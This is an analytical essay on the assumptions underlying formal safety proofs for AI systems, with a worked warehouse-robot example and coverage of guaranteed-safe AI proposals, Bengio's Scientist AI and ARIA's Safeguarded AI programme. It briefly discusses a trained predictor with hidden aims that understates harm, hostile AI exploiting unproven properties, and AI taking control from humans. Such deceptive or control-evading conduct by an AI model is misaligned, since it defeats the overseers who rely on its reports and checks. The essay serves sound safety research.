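# Choosing and justifying the axioms behind safety proofs about AI systems

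## What a safety proof about an AI system takes for granted

A safety proof about an AI system is a mathematical argument that the system, under stated conditions, will not cause certain kinds of harm. Such proofs come from formal verification, a branch of computer science. Engineers state in a formal language what a program should do, describe the program just as precisely, and then derive, step by step, that every run of the program does it. Unlike a test, which covers only the cases somebody tried, a proof covers every case the description allows, including those nobody thought of. A separate program, called a proof checker, can check the steps, so nobody has to rely on a mathematician who might miss an error.

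One of the best-known results concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program through which other programs reach the hardware). In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues reported a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code behave as specified. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 600 lines of assembler were correct. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output on the processors the tool supports, so the compiler no longer has to be assumed correct on those processors.

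An assumption is anything a proof uses without proving it, and an axiom is an assumption written into the proof's formal system. The field often advances by turning an assumption into a theorem, but the new theorem rests on assumptions of its own. This process cannot finish, because every proof needs premises. Safety proofs about an operating system kernel mostly make assumptions about computers, which people built to behave predictably. A proof about an AI system that drives a vehicle or advises patients needs assumptions about roads or bodies, and about what counts as harm. It is much less obvious who should choose these assumptions or why anyone should believe them.

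### World model, safety specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes AI systems that come with quantitative guarantees, and names three components that such a guarantee needs. A warehouse delivery robot can illustrate them.

A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs change the world. Without one, a proof can establish only relations between the system's inputs and outputs, for instance that the robot's controller commands the brakes whenever the sensor reports an obstacle. Proving that the robot stops in time also requires a description of the brakes and the floor. The model can leave out details such as the price of the cargo, as long as it has enough detail to describe the harm in question. If nobody can predict what a worker will do, the model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the proof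 must then hold for each of them.

A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. For the robot, it might be that the distance to any obstacle stays above zero while the robot moves. It is hard to write a comparable statement for a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person's life, and "harm" is vague, with borderline cases on which people disagree. Theorists have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but, as Dalrymple and colleagues grant, neither is easy to formalise in general.

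A verifier is the procedure that shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. The strongest result is a proof for all inputs. A weaker result can be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or a proof that the system comes closer to compliance as data or computing power grows. These results are relative to the world model because the verifier works on mathematical objects (a description of the system, a description of its surroundings and a definition of what is acceptable) and not on the warehouse itself.

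### Domain knowledge and the machine

Software engineers met this difficulty long before anyone applied it to AI. Requirements engineering is the part of their trade that works out what a system should achieve before anyone builds it, and in 1997 Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave it a compact scheme in a paper called "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering":

K, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, the condition the customer wants to hold in the world. S is the specification of the machine. K is domain knowledge, the statements about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. The sign ⊢ means that R follows from K and S by logic alone. In a safety proof, the world model belongs to K, and the safety specification corresponds to R, not to S, despite its name. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) describes the engineer's task as finding a K and an S that together yield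 a given R, after which implementing S is largely a technical matter. Zave later summed up the lesson of the 1997 paper by writing that, for requirements, only the environment counts.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains the difference by grammatical mood. Domain knowledge (K, which he writes as E) is in the indicative, used for statements of fact, while requirements and specifications are in the optative, used for wishes. In his lift example, S requires the software to bring the car up to a floor by setting the motor to "up", switching it on, waiting for the sensor at that floor, and switching the motor off. K includes the facts that the sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor and that the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. The car therefore halts a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is near enough. If wear lets the car coast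 for 14 inches, it halts almost six inches too high, even though the software has obeyed S.

A builder can make S true by building the machine accordingly, but writing software cannot make K true. K is a claim about the lift shaft, and someone has to check whether it holds. Jackson gives two reasons why people get K wrong. First, K has to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, and a new machine changes its environment, sometimes in ways that are very hard to predict. His examples are changes in traffic patterns and human habits. Second, the physical world, unlike a computer, is not already formalised. Almost any general statement about it has exceptions, and even ordinary nouns can be hard to define. For example, it is unclear whether a cancelled flight counts as a flight.

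The scheme also requires K and S to be consistent with each other. *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) explains that without this condition, every inconsistent specification would count as a solution, because anything follows from a contradiction. If K implies both that the lift car always coasts 8 inches and that it always coasts 14, one can prove that the lift is safe and also that it is unsafe. Such a proof is valid, and any proof checker would accept it, but it is vacuous because it gives no information about the lift. A proof is also vacuous if its specification is trivially met, as when a robot that never moves satisfies "no collision while moving".

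### Smith's argument and a reply

The best-known statement of the gap between a proof and the world is *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a talk that Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist then at Xerox, gave at a symposium on accidental nuclear war. It begins with a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people assessing the threat stayed calm, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York.

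Smith argues that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the alarm at Thule. Every program relies on a model, which picks out a few features of its subject and ignores the rest, because nobody could compute with all of them. But a computer that lands aircraft or releases drugs acts on real aircraft and real patients, with all the features the model left out. Engineers prove the program correct against a specification that uses the same model, so the proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. Smith proposed calling this agreement "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", because the proof doesn't show that the model fits the world. The moon was missing from the model at Thule, so it would have been missing from the specification too, and the proof could still have succeeded.

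Simulation doesn't help with this part of the problem either. A simulation is also a model, so running the program in it only tests the program against the model again. Smith thought that only use in the real setting tests the model, which is a problem for a missile defence system because its real setting is a missile attack.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who studied aviation accidents, thought the conclusion much too sweeping. In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) pointed out that some programs are about mathematics itself. A program that computes the greatest common divisor of two small numbers doesn't rely on an imperfect model of the world, and one can prove that it does what its users want, provided the chip works. The theorem can include that condition by stating that "either the hardware has failed or the answer is right". A theorem about an aircraft can treat its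 human operator the same way, by stating that if the operator follows the manual, the aircraft stays within its limits. Ladkin also argued against Smith using an old objection to John Locke's theory of perception. If designers knew the world only through their models, they could never tell whether a model resembled it. They sometimes can tell, so they must have some other access to the world.

Despite Ladkin's objections, most of Smith's argument still holds for AI systems that act among people. Ladkin's clear exceptions are mathematical, whereas a warehouse is a physical place. His conditional theorems are rigorous, but only because they assume the doubtful part in the "if", and Ladkin himself says that ensuring the "if" is a separate and trickier task. The point about access to the world is more helpful. People can compare a model with what it describes by measuring things and watching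 what happens. The rest of the argument about safety proofs requires only the narrower claim that they cannot make this comparison by proof alone.

### A robot on a wet floor

Suppose the warehouse robot travels at 2 m/s. Its sensor detects any obstacle up to 1.5 m ahead. The robot keeps its speed for the 0.2 s it takes to react, then brakes at a steady 2 m/s². The requirement is that it never hits a fixed obstacle.

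During the reaction time, the robot covers 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m. An object moving at speed v and braking at rate b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, which here is 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.0 m. The total is 1.4 m, which is less than the 1.5 m range. This proves the theorem that the robot stops at least 10 cm short of any fixed obstacle that first comes into range ahead of it. Real proofs of this kind are longer but use the same physics. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) contains machine-checked proofs for robots that steer along curves among moving obstacles, and the key formula includes the same v²/2b.

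After somebody mops the floor, the robot brakes at only 1 m/s² on the wet surface and needs 0.4 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 2.4 m to stop. If an obstacle comes into view at 1.5 m, the robot hits it at about 1.3 m/s.

The theorem is still true because it is conditional. If the robot brakes at 2 m/s² and the other premises hold, then it stops in time. A premise in K was false, and no proof checker would have caught this because every step of the proof is correct.

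The proof left a thin margin. To stop within the 1.1 m left after the reaction time, the robot must brake at 1.82 m/s² or better, so losing a tenth of its grip is enough to defeat the guarantee. An engineer could respond by proving a theorem with a weaker premise. At 1.5 m/s, with braking of at least 1 m/s², the robot needs at most 0.3 + 1.125 = 1.425 m to stop, so it is safe on both the dry floor and the wet one, though it moves a quarter slower. The new theorem still assumes a minimum braking rate, and a patch of oil could make that assumption false.

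*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presents a scheme for binding AI agents to formal agreements. It examines what must hold for a proof about a formal state (the record on which the proof relies) to protect anything outside that state. Let w be the real situation and s the formal state, and let ρ(w, s) mean that s describes w truly.

*Fidelity* is the condition that the formal state s keeps describing the real situation w accurately while the system runs. If ρ(w, s) holds when an operation starts, and the operation leads to w′ and s′, then ρ(w′, s′) must also hold. For example, the robot's state contains an entry for its braking power. When the robot rolls from dry concrete into a puddle, its real braking power drops but the entry stays the same, so fidelity fails.

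*Adequacy* means that meeting the formal specification is enough to provide the protection people wanted. If C(s) means that the formal state s meets the specification, and Safe(w) means that the real situation w is safe, then adequacy requires that ρ(w, s) and C(s) together imply Safe(w). Suppose the robot carries a plank that sticks out 20 cm in front, and the specification mentions only the robot's body. On the dry floor, the robot halts 10 cm from a worker who is standing still. Every entry in the formal state is true and the specification holds, but the plank has hit the worker. Once somebody has defined Safe to include the load, one can prove or refute adequacy by arithmetic. As Ciliberto and colleagues note, the proof does not settle whether that definition captures what people wanted.

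### Five kinds of assumption

The robot's theorem depends on premises of very different sorts, and evidence that supports one sort may be worthless for another.

Some assumptions concern the logic and the proof checker. The rules of inference must not lead from true premises to false conclusions, and the checker must apply them without error. The evidence for these assumptions is about as strong as evidence gets, because many people can study a logic that thousands of proofs share, and a checker can be small enough for experts to read in full. The seL4 project chose the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, whose designers minimized the code that has to be correct. Checking the same proof with a second, independently written checker also helps. For the robot, whose proof is a few lines of school physics, these assumptions are the least worrying.

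The proof also assumes that the real robot matches its description, with a controller that reacts within 0.2 s and brakes that engage on command. Part of this assumption can itself be proved, as happened with seL4's compiler. The rest has to be supported by inspection, timing measurements and records of how often parts fail. seL4's short list of what remains, which includes assembly code, boot code and hardware, shows reviewers where to spend their effort. Together with the proof checker and the definitions in the proof, this software and hardware make up the trusted base, everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean anything. Ladkin's "either the hardware has failed or…" is useful here as well. If the robot violates the second half of such a theorem, the theorem implies that the hardware has failed, so the owner should call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer.

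Assumptions about the world are empirical claims that need measurement, but a measurement generalizes further for some than for others. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde separates domain properties, which hold because of natural law, from domain hypotheses, which usually hold. It is a domain property that a body braking at rate b from speed v stops in a distance of v²/2b. It is a hypothesis that the floor allows braking at 2 m/s², and a friction test on Monday supports it only for that day. Van Lamsweerde's own example is a car whose handbrake releases automatically when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day, the air conditioning starts, the engine speeds up, and the handbrake releases. To find such cases, he negates the assumption and searches systematically for conditions that could make the negation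 true. This is a good method, but it finds only causes that somebody can think of.

Even a small chance of error in the world model compounds over time. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the robot's model has a one in ten thousand chance of going wrong in any second, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to about 6 per cent over an eight-hour shift of 28,800 seconds. The robot may well do far better than that, but the proof does not guarantee it. One answer is runtime monitoring, in which the robot checks whether its assumptions still hold, for instance by measuring wheel slip, and switches to a safe mode such as crawling if they do not. This requires further assumptions about how quickly the monitor detects a problem.

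Assumptions about people need separate treatment because people respond to the machine and some of them mean harm. The robot's theorem assumed a fixed obstacle. A worker walking towards it at 1 m/s covers 1.2 m in the 1.2 s it takes to stop, so the sensor would have to reach 2.6 m, even on a dry floor. Past behaviour is also a poor guide to what people will do. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would undercut an earlier safety record. Past frequencies are even less useful for attackers, because a million uneventful hours show that accidents are rare but are hardly relevant to a person who intends to tape over the sensor. Evidence about people comes from observation, from training and working rules, and, for attackers, from paying skilled testers to attack the system. A proof can also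 assume less about people. The ground-robot proofs assume only that an obstacle never exceeds a maximum speed V, wherever it goes, so only V needs evidence.

The remaining assumptions concern the meaning of "safe". Several definitions were available for the ground-robot proofs. "Passive safety" requires that the robot not touch anything while it is driving, but allows it to stop suddenly in front of a running child, who then crashes into it. "Passive friendly safety" also requires the robot to leave the other party room to stop. The choice between them depends on what people want, which measurements of floors or brakes cannot settle. The relevant evidence is the judgement of those who will share the floor with the robot, especially their reactions to concrete cases, and any later complaints.

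Concrete cases matter because people leave things out of definitions, even for tasks much simpler than safety. Smith imagined a program that must factor a number C into A and B with A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification. The programmer rules out 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Smith also imagined a contract for a refrigerator. The buyer would specify its temperature, power consumption and volume, but would never think to add that it must not throw projectiles when the door opens. Human suppliers fill such gaps with common sense, which a formal specification does not contain. Ladkin had one logical device for protecting a proof against broken hardware and another for careless operators, but could offer none for a wrong requirement.

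## What the proposals for guaranteed-safe AI assume, and the dispute over it

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have proposed that powerful AI systems should come with safety proofs. They broadly agree that a verifier should check the system against a specification relative to a world model, but they differ on where the premises should come from. Some would start from the laws of physics, and others from models that human experts have audited. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would have a machine infer its theories from data. Critics doubt that any of these sources can supply enough true premises to rule out the harms people worry about most.

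### Physics and hardware as a foundation

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, want premises that would hold even against an opponent far more intelligent than people. Their paper *Provably safe systems* (2023) relies on the premise that no intelligence can prove a false theorem or do what is physically impossible. In a 2023 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explained that by "provable" he meant that the laws of physics should make the harm impossible, not the weaker sense of persuading a judge.

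In their plan, software would carry a proof that it meets its specification, an idea called proof-carrying code that George Necula introduced in the 1990s. "Provably compliant hardware" would run only programs that carry such a proof, so software could not break a rule built into the hardware. Drones, graphics processors and DNA synthesisers would all contain a proof checker. AI systems could write the programs and search for the proofs, but they could not write the checker, which can be very small. One checker for the proof language Metamath takes 300 lines of Python. People would still write the specification, with AI help to make sure they left nothing out.

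Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the deployed software would not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify easily. AI would discover an algorithm by learning, and AI tools would then turn it into ordinary code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, illustrates the limits of this step with the example of a physicist, who can typically program a rocket-steering algorithm that she has discovered, but not the image processing by which she recognises her mother. If AI systems are like people in this respect, some of what they learn will never get into the verified code.

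The laws of physics also leave out many of the premises these proofs need, because they don't define locks, graphics processors or people. To prove that a lock opens only for the right key, someone must first describe the lock and work out how far the real one can depart from the description. Tegmark and Omohundro list this task among their open challenges. They write that any physical device behaves approximately like a computation, and that a theory of compliant hardware has to bound the error of the approximation. They would also like proofs that a device detects every physically possible attack, though they accept that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any hardware. Their proofs would therefore rest on physics plus a large set of engineering models that they leave for others to write.

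Some proponents of guaranteed-safe AI argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. They start from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem (not his better-known incompleteness theorem), which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful hostile AI may find that way. This argument works for a completely described computer, but less well for a robot in a warehouse. If nobody can prove from the axioms that the robot stops in time, then the robot hits something in some situation that fits the axioms. That situation might require a wet floor, which may never occur in that warehouse. The missing proof shows only that the axioms don't rule out the accident. The argument is stronger against an adversary, who could wet the floor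 deliberately.

### Six levels of world model

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple and 14 others. The paper covers a family of approaches and defines a guaranteed safe AI system by three conditions. The specification must express society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee. The world model must include every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification, erring, where feasible, toward including too much rather than too little.

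The condition on the world model is the hardest to check, because a verifier can't detect that the model omits something, such as puddles. Someone or something outside the proof has to vouch that the model is complete. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of getting a world model from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked, and who or what vouches for the model changes across the ranking.

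At Level 0 there is no world model. The assumptions are implicit in the training data and the code, so whoever collected the data supplied them, probably without noticing. At Level 1, the world model is a black-box simulator trained on data, and nobody can read its content. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that predictive accuracy, which might lead people to trust such a simulator, doesn't establish safety on its own. Errors in observation, memory or planning can spread into unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates.

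At Level 2, a machine learns to generate causal models, which state what causes what and with what probability. People test the machine by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have written. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for a similar approach, in which an agent refines a predictive model and builds a symbolic abstraction of it that a verifier can analyse. According to this position paper, recent methods can already learn world models whose abstraction error is measurable. A proof can use a number for the error, but not a vague claim that the model is roughly right. However, a measured error describes only the situations in which it was measured.

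At Level 3, human experts audit the causal models in full, even if a machine wrote them. At Level 4, someone has proved that the model is a "sound abstraction" of fundamental physical laws, meaning that it allows everything the detailed dynamics allow. Suppose a coarse model of a robot records only whether its speed is below 1 m/s, between 1 and 2 m/s, or above 2 m/s. The abstraction is sound if the model allows every change between these bands that the real robot can make. It may also allow changes that never happen, which leads to false alarms, but it can't miss an accident that the detailed physics allows. The model's content comes from physical law, and a chain of proofs connects that law to the behavior of robots. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes such models as still challenging to construct.

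At Level 5 there is again no world model, because the specification holds in all possible worlds and nobody needs to identify ours. This greatly limits what the specification can guarantee. For any button, there is a possible world in which pressing it hurts somebody, so a theorem about all worlds can concern only the machine's own behaviour, for instance that it never commands more than a certain voltage.

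Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues place such models at Level 4 or 5, which seems too high. Their definition of Level 4 requires a proof from physical law, and an engineer's model of traffic rarely has one. It usually relies on the judgement of experts, as Level 3 describes. A single system can also mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and weaker ones of the people around it.

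### Who writes the specification

For safety specifications, the same authors give a scale from 0 to 7.

| Level | Form of the specification | Who or what supplies the content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody |
| 1 | Verdicts on the system's safety | A pool of human judges |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language | People write it, and a black-box AI system interprets it |
| 3 | Formal rules for limited properties | Engineers, by hand |
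| 4 | A logical formula that contains learned concepts | People write the formula, and neural networks link words such as "person" to physical states |
| 5 | Formal rules assembled from smaller parts | AI systems write the parts, and people audit all of them |
| 6 | Formal rules for comprehensive safety | People, by hand and with great effort |
| 7 | Everything humans might want, in every context | The authors name no source |

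The scale ranks specifications by how much safety they would bring if they were correct, and the higher ones are harder to get right. Engineers routinely write rules for limited properties in collision avoidance and medical-device software, and other engineers can read them. A specification of everything humans might want would bring the most safety, but no one could tell whether a given formula was that specification.

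Learning the specification from data about what people prefer still requires assumptions about how people's choices reflect what they want. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit many different sets of preferences. A more promising suggestion is to specify the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can define formally what it means for a camera to recognise pedestrians correctly, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to define. This makes the specification easier to write, but the proof still needs some premise about how the camera performs.

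### People as a set of possible behaviours

Many world models will have to include people. An accurate, human-readable model of a person may be impossible, and it would amount to a human-level AI. Dalrymple and colleagues instead suggest using nondeterminism, which here means proving that the specification holds for every behaviour in a set, without assigning probabilities to them.

The warehouse robot from the wet-floor example shows what this costs. Let V be the highest speed at which a worker might come towards it. At speed v, the robot takes 0.2 s to react and another v/2 seconds to brake at 2 m/s², and the worker keeps coming all the while. With a sensor range of 1.5 m, the robot is certain to have stopped before any contact if

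0.2v + v²/4 + V(0.2 + v/2) ≤ 1.5.

If V is zero, so that all obstacles stand still, the robot can travel at just under 2.1 m/s. If workers may walk at 1 m/s, the limit falls to just under 1.3 m/s, and if they may hurry at 2 m/s, it falls to just under 0.8 m/s. If they may run at 5 m/s, the robot must stay below 0.2 m/s. A worker who sprints at 7.5 m/s covers the 1.5 m during the robot's reaction time, so only a robot that never moves can pass.

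Allowing a larger set of human behaviours makes the premise easier to believe but the robot less useful. An engineer who wants the robot to move faster has to remove behaviours from the set, for instance by assuming that nobody runs in the aisles. That assumption is also a claim about people, and a supervisor has to enforce it. The trade-off is much worse for a chatbot. If the model of human behaviour allows every possible reaction to a piece of advice, including absurd and violent ones, the only output that anyone can prove harmless is no advice. To prove that any advice is harmless, someone must decide which reactions to exclude, with no equivalent of a top running speed to guide the choice.

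### Theories inferred from data

Bengio's proposal, called Scientist AI, would leave the choice among theories to Bayesian inference, the rule for updating probabilities in the light of evidence. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give its most detailed safety argument so far. The system starts with a prior P₀, a distribution over causal models that favours shorter ones. It then takes into account a dataset D of n observations, which gives the posterior

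Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ).

Computing this exactly is not feasible, so training produces a predictor Q that approximates it. The dataset separates what people observed from what they said. It records "The Earth is flat" only as a claim made by a certain source, and the predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. A guardrail then uses Q to estimate how much a proposed output would raise the probability of a harmful event H, compared with giving no output, and blocks the output if the increase is too large.

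Suppose the robot uses two theories of braking, one in which the floor always allows 2 m/s² and one in which it allows only 1 m/s² after mopping. Their prior probabilities are 90 and 10 per cent. After a thousand stops on a dry floor, the posterior probabilities are the same, because both theories predict those stops equally well. When the robot reaches a freshly mopped aisle, the predictor puts the chance of a crash at 10 per cent, and the guardrail stops the robot. This is much better than using a single confident model that doesn't account for mopping.

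Bengio and colleagues state the assumptions that the robot's caution depends on. At least one of the candidate causal models must be correct, because a theory outside the candidates gets no weight, whatever the data. In support, they point out that the candidates include programs of any length, which can express every known scientific theory. The data must be informative enough to reveal, in the limit, everything about the causal structure that observation can reveal. Future events must follow causal mechanisms already at work in the past. The predictor must also understand a sentence such as "a worker is hurt" in the intended way. They offer informal arguments for this last assumption and suggest tests, but they say they have not proved it.

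The main theorem addresses a different danger, namely that training might by accident produce a predictor with hidden aims, which understates harm again and again in a coordinated way. It bounds the probability of this at any point in training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues define R by sorting all possible predictors into bands with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability is at most one in ten thousand. If C were a million, the bound would be 1, which gives no information. Bengio and colleagues expect both numbers to be small because a dangerous predictor needs many matching errors and because the training process must never reward a predictor for the effects of its answers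 on the world. Nobody has measured either number for a real system.

Even if both numbers are tiny, the guarantee is relative to the posterior, not to the world. The authors write that their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. The theorems also don't cover misuse, rigged priors or datasets, and honest mistakes caused by lack of data. Designers choose the harmful event H. The authors admit that choosing an H that withstands optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem, but they think an imperfect choice is good enough for a guardrail. In the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, this approach yields a Level 2 world model, or Level 4 with further checks. It replaces the expert who vouches for a theory with premises about priors, data and language, which are more general but not obviously easier to verify.

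### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder in the UK, has tried to turn these ideas into working tools. Its programme Safeguarded AI started with a budget of £59m (ARIA, *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*). The first director was David Dalrymple, who was also first author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), described a "gatekeeper", a safeguard that lets an autonomous AI system operate only after a proof has shown that the risk stays below a set limit. One strand of the programme would build a language and software for models, specifications and proofs. Another would adapt frontier AI (the most capable general models) to work with them, and a third would try the result in industry.

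Dalrymple wanted the world models to be the "root of trust" for the whole certificate, and concluded that teams of people must audit them. The modelling language therefore had to be readable by humans as well as suitable for formal proof. He did not think people could write the models without help, because the world's complexity is endless. Roughly human-level AI systems would propose changes to a model, and people would review every change, much as programmers review each other's code.

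The thesis also gave an example of a safety specification. In words, it requires that

the probability that someone comes to harm under the AI controller who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing is below 1 in 10,000.

Dalrymple offered this only as an illustration, but it shows how many decisions a short formula can contain. "Harmed" still needs a definition, and the comparison with doing nothing is also a choice. If the AI runs a power grid and a city would go dark without it, the formula excludes everyone whom the blackout would have harmed, so the AI could harm them in some other way without violating it. The formula also treats one victim the same as a thousand, because it depends only on whether there is a victim.

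Dalrymple hoped that by the end of the programme he could show an AI system with quantitative guarantees that outperformed existing operations in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. He also hoped for a worldwide scientific consensus that frontier AI could be used only inside such safeguards. He thought countries and companies might agree to this if the wait for unrestricted superhuman AI was under 15 years and the safeguarded systems delivered more than 5 per cent of its economic value in the meantime.

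The programme changed direction in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities he had meant to fund would soon arrive anyway. The money and effort would go into the toolkit instead. As a first demonstration, he favoured a formally verified firewall to protect connections over the open internet, which power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use in place of dedicated wires.

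The second thesis followed in May 2026 under a new director, Nora Ammann. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that £18 million has moved from adapting AI models to building tools. She also judges that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Energy, transport and medical devices are to follow as the tools mature.

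Ammann keeps much of the original plan, including a common mathematical language for world models and specifications that compare the AI with doing nothing. She is more explicit than Dalrymple was about what people must still trust. As AI takes over the search for proofs, she writes, that trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people need to audit carefully. For models of the climate or of epidemics, she suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. Smith said something close to this in 1985 about all proofs of correctness. It is a considerable retreat from a root of trust, because a consistent set of equations about an epidemic can still be wrong.

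The programme thus gave up its own machine-learning effort and stopped counting on an international agreement to use frontier AI only behind gatekeepers. It postponed, but did not abandon, the guarantees for physical systems. Dalrymple said that information technology offers quicker feedback and that time was short. Neither Dalrymple nor Ammann says the programme changed course because world models can't work. But the change does put off the hardest test. A firewall's surroundings consist largely of other computers and of messages in known formats, and a proof can allow for every possible message. Success with a firewall would therefore be little evidence that anyone can write a trustworthy model of a hospital.

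### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on automatically generated inputs, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that a world model only moves the safety problem around, because its developers still have to convince him that it matches reality closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

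Dalrymple and colleagues answered this kind of objection by arguing that any strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. They added that if nobody can build a model good enough to show that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure by other means that it does.

This is a good answer to anyone who would reject safety proofs in favour of testing alone. A company that tests a chatbot on ten thousand questions and then releases it assumes that users will ask similar questions, and it may never write that assumption down. The answer is weaker against Hatfield-Dodds, because a threat model also states its assumptions, in plain English and with far less work. The formal version's one clear advantage is that a proof checker rejects any argument with a missing step. Someone can write "the robot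 will stop in time" in a threat model without thinking about friction, but can't prove it without a premise about braking. The checker doesn't test whether that premise is true, so Hatfield-Dodds is right that this work remains to be done.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that good world models must be possible if AI is dangerous in the way many people fear. An AI that could take control from humans would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and it could do so only if the world were predictable enough. This argument falls short because a successful plan requires accurate predictions along only one path, while a safety proof has to cover every path that leads to harm. The AI's knowledge might also take a form that no human can audit, which would make it of little use as a root of trust.

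Hatfield-Dodds raises two further objections. He considers the weights of neural networks (the numbers they learn in training) far too numerous for verification tools, and he adds that proofs which treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact can be irrelevant to the real machine. These objections count against verifying a large network directly, but they don't apply to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace the network with ordinary code. Nor do they apply to an option in Dalrymple's thesis, where a verifier checks each action before the system takes it and hands over to a simpler backup controller if the check fails.

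He also argues that verified software can't replace work on the safety of general AI. Ordinary code won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, he says, and anyone can turn a harmless AI tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. If he is right, Tegmark and Omohundro are wrong to claim in their subtitle that they have found the only path to controllable AI. This doesn't undermine Ammann's programme, since a verified firewall is worth having whatever happens to the rest of AI. Hatfield-Dodds says he broadly favours using AI to write verified software.

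### Missing models and missing measurements

A proof about the physical world needs rules for how the world changes and a description of its current state. No one has a complete set of rules for much of biology, or for nearly everything that involves people's minds. Even where the rules are known, the measurements needed to describe the current state may be missing. If small errors in a process double every second, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre grows to a metre in 20 seconds, and an instrument a thousand times more precise would delay this by only ten seconds.

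Dalrymple and colleagues, including Omohundro, answer that the relevant physics is known. As far as anyone can tell, current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and effects such as quantum gravity appear irrelevant to today's AI systems. One can therefore prove safety relative to those theories and have the specification require the system to stay within the domain where they hold.

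A proof about an ordinary machine based on current physics is unlikely to become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories, although Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), suggested that such proofs might. Einstein's revision of Newton's mechanics, for example, changes the calculated kinetic energy of a robot moving at 2 m/s by a few parts in 10¹⁷, which is too little to matter in a warehouse.

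Knowing the fundamental laws does not provide a usable model, though. Many steps of approximation separate the equations of particle physics from a statement about rubber wheels on wet concrete. Engineers choose different approximations for friction, fluids and semiconductors, and often fit the numbers to experiments instead of deriving them from more fundamental laws. A Level 4 world model would need a proof for each step. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that the computational complexity would be immense, and hope to reduce it by combining separately verified modules. The laws also do not supply the measurements. A model can represent a missing measurement as a range of possible values, but a wide range slows the system down, as a wide range of human behaviour slowed the robot.

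Dalrymple had already allowed for these difficulties when he chose his test cases. In his 2024 thesis, he looked for areas with a solid scientific consensus, where people can make detailed enough measurements and where small differences in starting conditions don't swamp the prediction. Grid management fits these criteria fairly well, but epidemics and the weather, which he also listed as possible applications, fit them much less well.

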